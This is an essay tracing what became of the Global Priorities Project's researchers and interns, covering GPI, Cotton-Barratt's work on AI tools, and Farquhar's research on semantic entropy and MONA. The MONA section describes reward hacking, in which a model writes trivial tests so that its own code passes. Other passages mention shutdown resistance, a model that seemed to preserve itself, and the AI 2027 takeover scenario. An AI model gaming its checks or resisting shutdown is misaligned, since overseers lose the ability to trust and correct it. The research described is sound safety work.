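The institute changed its name during 2017. Hutchinson explained why in an interview, *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). The founders wanted to study what governments and international bodies should do, but newcomers tended to hear "effective altruism" as advice for individuals. They also wanted a name that had few existing associations for academics and that would last, because the young effective altruism movement might rename itself within a few years and an institute at a very old university could not easily follow.

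Hutchinson hoped the institute would become the academic wing of effective altruism. She compared the plan with the rise of neoliberal economics, which had a poor reputation in the 1940s but became dominant by the 1970s, partly because its supporters developed it in universities. Academics advise ministers and journalists, and they teach people who later hold power. GPI's approach, if it worked, would take decades, whereas GPP had tried to influence officials within months through short memos.

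The university would not let the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hire anyone until it had the money for the whole contract, and a permanent post needed an endowment of about £5 million. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* reported more than £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a commitment of over £1 million from the financier Luke Ding. According to Wiblin and colleagues, GPI planned to let researchers spend half their time on any topic they liked, because work on GPI's own questions could be hard to publish in the best journals and might damage their careers.

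GPI's first three researchers were Greaves, MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. None came from GPP's staff, although MacAskill had signed its 2014 brief. FHI, GPP's other parent organisation, was more directly involved in GPI and formally employed Greaves until the university recognised the institute.

### A research agenda for academics

In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues set out GPI's plans. They wrote for academics, above all philosophers and economists, and labelled each question with its subfields. They reasoned that effective altruism already moved a lot of money, but that many of its ideas lacked rigorous foundations and had made little impression on universities.

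GPI planned to focus mainly on longtermism for at least two years. Cotton-Barratt had worried that stressing the far future would put outsiders off GPP, but GPI chose the topic partly because academics had neglected it. The agenda's questions include whether humanity's continued existence is good in expectation, whether economic growth makes catastrophe more likely, and whether expected value is the right guide when there is a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. GPP had mostly taken a position on such matters and moved on to the practical question.

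GPP's influence on the agenda is visible in its citations. Greaves and colleagues cite two of Cotton-Barratt's FHI reports from 2015, one on how to spread risk reduction over time and one, with Ord, on the definition of existential risk. They recommend his talk *Prospecting for Gold* as an introduction to the theory and include GPP's website in a short list of sites to read. They list most of his other work under "informal discussion", next to blog posts. They leave open how quickly returns diminish within the most important causes, and cite a post by the researcher Carl Shulman on this question instead of the logarithmic model. GPI's founders therefore thought GPP's work useful but did not regard it as finished research.

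### What governments should pay to prevent catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley (2024) returned to the subject of GPP's policy briefs in a GPI paper, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and that longtermism is the wrong reason to give governments for doing so.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot use the usual longtermist argument to guide their policy. According to that argument, if enough people might live in the future, even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government that followed it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its own citizens for tiny reductions in risk.

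Their alternative is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method that governments already use for road safety and pollution. A rough calculation shows why it can justify large sums. American agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million, and the country has about 340 million people. Suppose a programme reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all of them by one in a thousand:

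340 million × 1/1,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

The government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a programme and the benefits would still far exceed the cost, even without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. If the programme reduced the risk by only one in a million, however, it would be worth $3.4 billion. This result depends on an estimate of the risk reduction that nobody can check against past events. GPP's 2014 brief, which counted lost economic output instead of lives, had the same weakness.

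The case for excluding longtermism is less clear. Governments pursue many aims without taking any of them to the limit, as when they help the poor without giving away everything they have. A government could give weight to future generations in the same way, and many people who have never heard of longtermism would think human extinction especially terrible. Shulman and Thornley leave some room for this, because their test also counts what citizens would willingly pay for altruistic reasons. The two sides disagree about what a government should do once it has funded every measure that passes the test. As long as governments are far from that point, both would recommend much the same policies.

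The paper supports the approach to advising that GPP had taken in practice. GPP's staff personally cared about the long-run future, but they mostly advised officials on risk registers, research budgets and insurance.

### GPI's work on AI and its closure

In its last years GPI published a good deal on AI. Elliott Thornley, co-author of the paper on catastrophes, worked on the "shutdown problem": how to design a capable AI agent that does useful work but does not resist shutdown. He proposed training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up, or to deceive anyone, to keep running. Other staff wrote about AI takeover, economic growth under advanced AI, and whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally.

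The Global Priorities Institute's publication list includes criticism of the case for worrying about AI as well as arguments for it. David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the idea that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, and he also criticises how longtermists calculate the value of reducing existential risk. Few of the publications are addressed to governments. The exceptions include a 2024 submission to a United Nations report on governing AI, and a paper by Greaves, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and others on how society can adapt to advanced AI.

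GPI closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years. It gave no reason in its closing statement, saying only that interested researchers would continue many threads of its work. Open Philanthropy had recommended another £2.4 million for GPI's running costs some time after February 2023. GPI belonged to the same philosophy faculty as FHI, but there is no public evidence that a conflict with the faculty ended GPI too.

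Hutchinson, comparing the plan with neoliberalism, allowed several decades for it, so seven years is too short to judge it. In that time GPI held 20 workshops and placed research assistants from its economics programme at universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Any effect GPI has on policy will probably come through these people, and will be very hard to trace.

### Cotton-Barratt's later career

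After GPP broke up, Cotton-Barratt divided his time between FHI and CEA's research team. From 2018 he directed FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which paid people early in their careers to spend up to two years exploring important questions before they chose a speciality. He also continued to work on theory, and wrote a paper with Greaves on what to do when we are unsure which moral theory is right. The paper models the theories as parties negotiating a deal. It appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2023, and the Global Priorities Institute lists it among its publications.

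Cotton-Barratt announced in February 2023 that he had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed CEA.

Cotton-Barratt has since worked as a consultant for Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI. MacAskill and the former GPP intern Max Dalton also work there. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob argued that people should speed up certain uses of AI instead of waiting for them to appear. He was still developing the argument in 2026.

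The argument starts from the order in which AI abilities arrive. Some make the world more dangerous, for example by making weapons easier to design. Others could help people cope, such as systems that forecast events, check the reasoning behind a major decision, or help rival states and companies find an agreement that both can trust. General progress in AI will eventually produce both kinds, but developers can speed up a particular tool by collecting the right data, building a usable product and devoting computing power to it. Even a few months could matter if a helpful tool then arrives before the danger it is meant to deal with.

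One objection is that general models improve so quickly that special effort is wasted. Suppose a team builds a forecasting tool, expecting it to be six months ahead of anything comparable. If a new general model can do the same job after two months, the team has gained only two months. And if the tool is profitable, some company would probably have built it anyway.

This is a serious problem for any tool that does little more than make someone else's model convenient to use. It matters less when the slow part lies outside the model. A ministry will want to see a forecasting system's track record before relying on it, and building that record takes time however good the next model is. Two rival companies may need months of talks before they accept any system as a neutral judge of whether each is keeping its promises. Work on these slow parts is still useful after a better model replaces the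 original, and the market may neglect it because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

Misuse is a harder problem. A tool that helps governments agree on safety rules could also help companies fix prices or military officers plan a coup, and better planning tools could speed up dangerous research as well as safety work. The general argument is therefore not enough to decide whether a particular tool should come sooner, because that also depends on who would use it first and for what.

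Much of this resembles Cotton-Barratt's earlier work at GPP. Timing was already central to the project's AI grant proposal and to his 2015 report on spreading risk reduction over time. He still asks what extra effort would change, given what others will do anyway. This consideration lowers the value of most research, because someone else would have solved the same problem a little later. He thinks that with AI tools, even a short delay may be too long.

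## Sebastian Farquhar's move to machine learning, and the careers of other staff and interns

### From policy to a doctorate

Farquhar left FHI in 2017 but stayed in Oxford to begin a doctorate in machine learning under the computer scientist Yarin Gal. His earlier career had little to do with machine learning. *Seb Farquhar*, an old profile on the effective altruism movement's main website, lists a master's degree in physics and philosophy, a job at the consultancy McKinsey and a place on the founding team of 80,000 Hours.

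Farquhar later held a junior research fellowship in computer science at Christ Church, an Oxford college, and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022. He finished his thesis the same year and remained an associate of Gal's group until 2025, supervising students with Gal.

Farquhar does not seem to have explained publicly why he left policy, but he has explained his choice of subject. In January 2022 a doctoral student posted *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student had chosen Bayesian machine learning because it seemed relevant to AI safety, but now doubted that it was. Farquhar replied that he had started his own doctorate with exactly the same reasoning and shared the doubts.

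Bayesian methods treat beliefs as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. A neural network that did this properly could provide a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. One application Farquhar studied was screening eye scans for damage from diabetes, where such a network could refer doubtful cases to a specialist. The exact calculation is impossible for large networks, so researchers use approximations. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) objected that the strict theory only divides reasoning into rational and irrational, and classes every practical method as irrational. He proposed judging an approximation by how well it does on tasks that need good estimates of uncertainty, such as choosing which examples a person should label next.

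In his reply to the student, he wrote that exact AI alignment was probably impossible too, and that he was trying to learn from approximate inference what makes an approximation good or bad.

### Semantic entropy

His best-known paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Nature*. Farquhar and his colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both false and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of a certain cancer drug might name the right protein mutation on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The paper builds on a method that Farquhar and Gal had already published with Lorenz Kuhn.

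The method puts the same question to a model about ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. A language model then compares the answers and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The last step is to measure how spread out the groups are, using entropy:

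H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the result is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Ten answers that agree give an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). This simple version only counts answers. The main version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to them, and the two performed about equally well.

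Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can consistently give the same answer in different words. A measure based on wording alone would wrongly count those differences as uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Given a right and a wrong answer chosen at random, semantic entropy rated the right one as more certain 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy based on wording scored 69%, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true scored within a percentage point of that. The grouping was sometimes too strict, as when it counted answers giving the exact launch date of a television service as disagreeing with answers giving only the year.

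The method cannot detect a mistake that a model makes every time, as the paper acknowledged. In 2024 this gap seemed tolerable because arbitrary errors were a large share of all errors, but it looks more serious now. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested standard semantic entropy on GPT-5.4. It scored between 48% and 62% on seven datasets, which is close to guessing on several of them. Depending on the dataset, for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, the sampled answers all fell into one group. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a correct answer that the model is sure of.

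Pawar and colleagues, however, modified the original method. They grouped answers by a numerical score of text similarity, without checking whether the answers implied each other, so two financial summaries that differed in one crucial figure could easily end up in the same group. A variant that used the same similarity scores but skipped the grouping reached 75% on the financial summaries, compared with 49% for the standard version, which suggests that the answers did differ and the grouping had hidden this. But the variant reached only 55% on a set of general-knowledge questions, so coarse grouping is not the whole explanation.

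Long answers cause a different problem, because a model that has invented one fact tends to invent others that fit it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on these later fabrications than on the first one, although they were almost four times as common. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Other researchers have tried to fix the method or reduce the computation it needs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) improved detection by more than 13% in cases where semantic entropy was confident, but the technique needs access to a model's internal values, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Sampling ten answers to every question also takes a lot of computation. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Jannik Kossen, the second author of the *Nature* paper, and others designed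 probes to get a similar signal with less. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a safety gate that can readily be used in clinical work. Given the GPT-5.4 results, a hospital should test the method on its own model before relying on it.

### MONA

The *Nature* paper set aside models that give false answers because training rewarded them for it. Farquhar worked on a version of that problem at DeepMind.

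In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to high scores. Sometimes the system scores well in a way its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the scoring, but this fails when the cheating is spread over several steps and nobody can recognise it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive for such cheating without having to detect it.

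MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training gives an action credit for its own reward and all later rewards. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it is likely to be. The overseer, who can be a person or another AI model, makes this judgement without seeing the action's consequences. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look sensible to the overseer.

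One test environment was a two-step programming exercise in which a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for code that passed them. The obvious way to cheat was to write correct but trivial tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model earns 1.0 for writing either thorough or trivial tests, and that its code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for the thorough ones. Under MONA, only the first step's reward counts towards the choice of tests, and it is 1.0 either way, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier. It also gains nothing by writing thorough tests unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

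Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. Its code then scored highly on its own tests and badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards, the MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set.

The setting of this demonstration was very artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Some kinds of approval also undo the benefit. In an experiment on loan applications, they based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, and the cheating came back. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers.

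MONA also reduces performance. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that baffled the experts watching and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA system would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss was too great to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes could do limited damage, and recommended better monitoring first. They meant MONA for systems that are far more capable than people and whose plans nobody could reliably judge.

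### Policy from inside a company

Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind, led by Rohin Shah, is the main group there working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe a shift over two years from ideas meant for distant future systems towards changes to the Gemini models that Google now sells. One reason is that near-future Gemini models might drive AI research themselves, and the team wants them to be aligned if they do.

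The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features that people can understand. When these mostly failed to help with practical tasks, the researchers moved most of their effort elsewhere. They helped build probes, small detectors that read a model's internal state, into Google's defences against misuse. They also investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Other members study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and MONA is part of this work. In one study on fact-checking, AI-generated evidence helped human raters a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and stated confidence could lead them to trust the AI too much.

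The team's work closest to policy is on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules on which dangerous capabilities in a model call for stronger security or limits on its use. Shah and Farquhar write that their team did much of the early work. The second version clarified what protection each capability level required and added a section on misalignment, the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims. They say no other company's framework had such a section at the time. The third version covered harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added lighter obligations for less severe risks. Many other teams at Google now share the work.

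This looks much like what GPP tried to do with the National Risk Assessment. Both require deciding which dangers to track, how to grade them and what should follow from a high grade. Farquhar's purpose has not changed much either. His stated main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm from catastrophic outcomes of artificial general intelligence, which is close to what GPP wanted from governments in its 2014 brief.

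GPP, however, could only send memos to officials, whereas a team inside Google can help write a rule and then build what it requires. The framework apparently gave the team time to do this. Shah and Farquhar say it got the company to start on protections well before they were needed, such as the probes, which required changes to many parts of Google's systems. The work is hard even for insiders. Shah told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and that a change made for safety can unexpectedly make it fail others.

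However, ministers answer to Parliament for the national risk assessment, while Google wrote the framework for itself and could relax it if a rule became too expensive. It therefore seems fair to call this part of the job policy work, but it is company policy and no substitute for public policy. The evidence for the framework's influence is also limited because, like GPP's claims about the aid budget, it comes from people involved in the work. Outsiders can compare the published versions, but they can't see what Google would have done without the framework. The summary doesn't separate Farquhar's contribution from everyone else's.

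### The other staff

Niel Bowerman, who trained as a climate physicist, had helped to run CEA since its early days and worked for GPP for only about two months. After a period as assistant director of FHI, he moved to 80,000 Hours, where he specialised in careers in AI policy and became chief executive in 2024. The following year, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on the risks of advanced AI. Bowerman may therefore have more influence over who enters AI policy than anyone else who worked for GPP. His two months there probably do not explain this influence, because he was already a senior figure at CEA, which created the project.

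John Halstead's later work is more clearly connected to the project's. He had a doctorate in political philosophy. In 2018 he published a paper on whether research into solar geoengineering would reduce existential risk, a subject he and his co-authors had covered in the Finnish report a year earlier. He then worked at Founders Pledge, where he wrote about climate charities, and produced a long report on climate change to accompany MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He joined GovAI after several years of work on climate.

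Stefan Schubert moved from CEA's research team to experimental psychology at Oxford. With Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, he asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most thought the loss was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% and everyone dying. Many longtermists think the cost in the second case is far greater, because extinction also removes all future generations. The study is psychology rather than policy advice, but it matters to anyone who wants public support for policies against extinction, which GPP used to work on. Schubert and Caviola later wrote a book, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024), on why people give to ineffective charities.

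### The interns

GPP had five summer interns in 2014 and 2015, who typically stayed six to eight weeks. Three of them went on to prominent jobs in effective altruism or AI policy.

Max Dalton, the only intern in 2014, stayed closest to the project. After working on CEA's research team, he ran CEA from 2019 until early 2023 and later joined Forethought.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an intern in 2015, is the best known. He worked at two small research groups, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, before joining OpenAI's governance staff in 2022. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project,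 a forecasting non-profit.

In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass people within about three years. In one ending, the companies keep racing and the AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down in time, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said a month later that he had read it, making it one of the few works by people connected with GPP to reach such a senior politician.

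Nicolas Moës, an economist and another of the 2015 interns, went into European technology policy. He joined The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, led its work on the European Union and had become its executive director by 2024. During the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, The Future Society argued that the law should place obligations on the developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and the final Act does. Many other groups and several governments wanted the same thing, so dividing the credit is as hard as it was with the £2.5 billion of aid.

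### Influence or selection

Three successes out of five interns is a striking rate, but it isn't good evidence for GPP's training because the project didn't pick its interns at random. A student who spends a summer with a tiny Oxford team working on catastrophic risk is already unusually interested in the subject, and the team would have chosen the most able applicants. Such interns would be likely to have good careers in the field even if the internship taught them nothing.

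Comparing the interns with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to separate the two explanations. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and five interns would be too few to settle much.

The individual histories are more useful. Dalton's is the best case for GPP's influence, because he went from the internship to a job at the same organisation, CEA, and later ran it. CEA presumably hired him partly because staff there had seen his work, though he might have found another way in. The case is weaker for Kokotajlo, who had two other employers in the seven years between GPP and OpenAI. *AI 2027* and GPP's model of safety spending both depend heavily on when AI will reach human level, but people throughout effective altruism were arguing about that question in 2015. Moës's work on EU law is at least as far from anything GPP did as Kokotajlo's work is.

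A short internship can still affect a career through an introduction or a reference, or by persuading someone that a strange interest could become a job. These effects rarely leave a public record, so the interns are the best source. A clear statement from one of them that the summer had changed his plans would be stronger evidence than the whole list of later job titles.

The case that GPP shaped later careers is weaker for staff whose careers were already under way when they joined. Farquhar had helped to start 80,000 Hours before he joined GPP, and Bowerman had worked on building CEA. GPP gave Farquhar two years of practice thinking about catastrophic risk and dealing with officials, which may well be useful to him at Google. But the machine learning research he is known for depended on skills he learned after leaving GPP.
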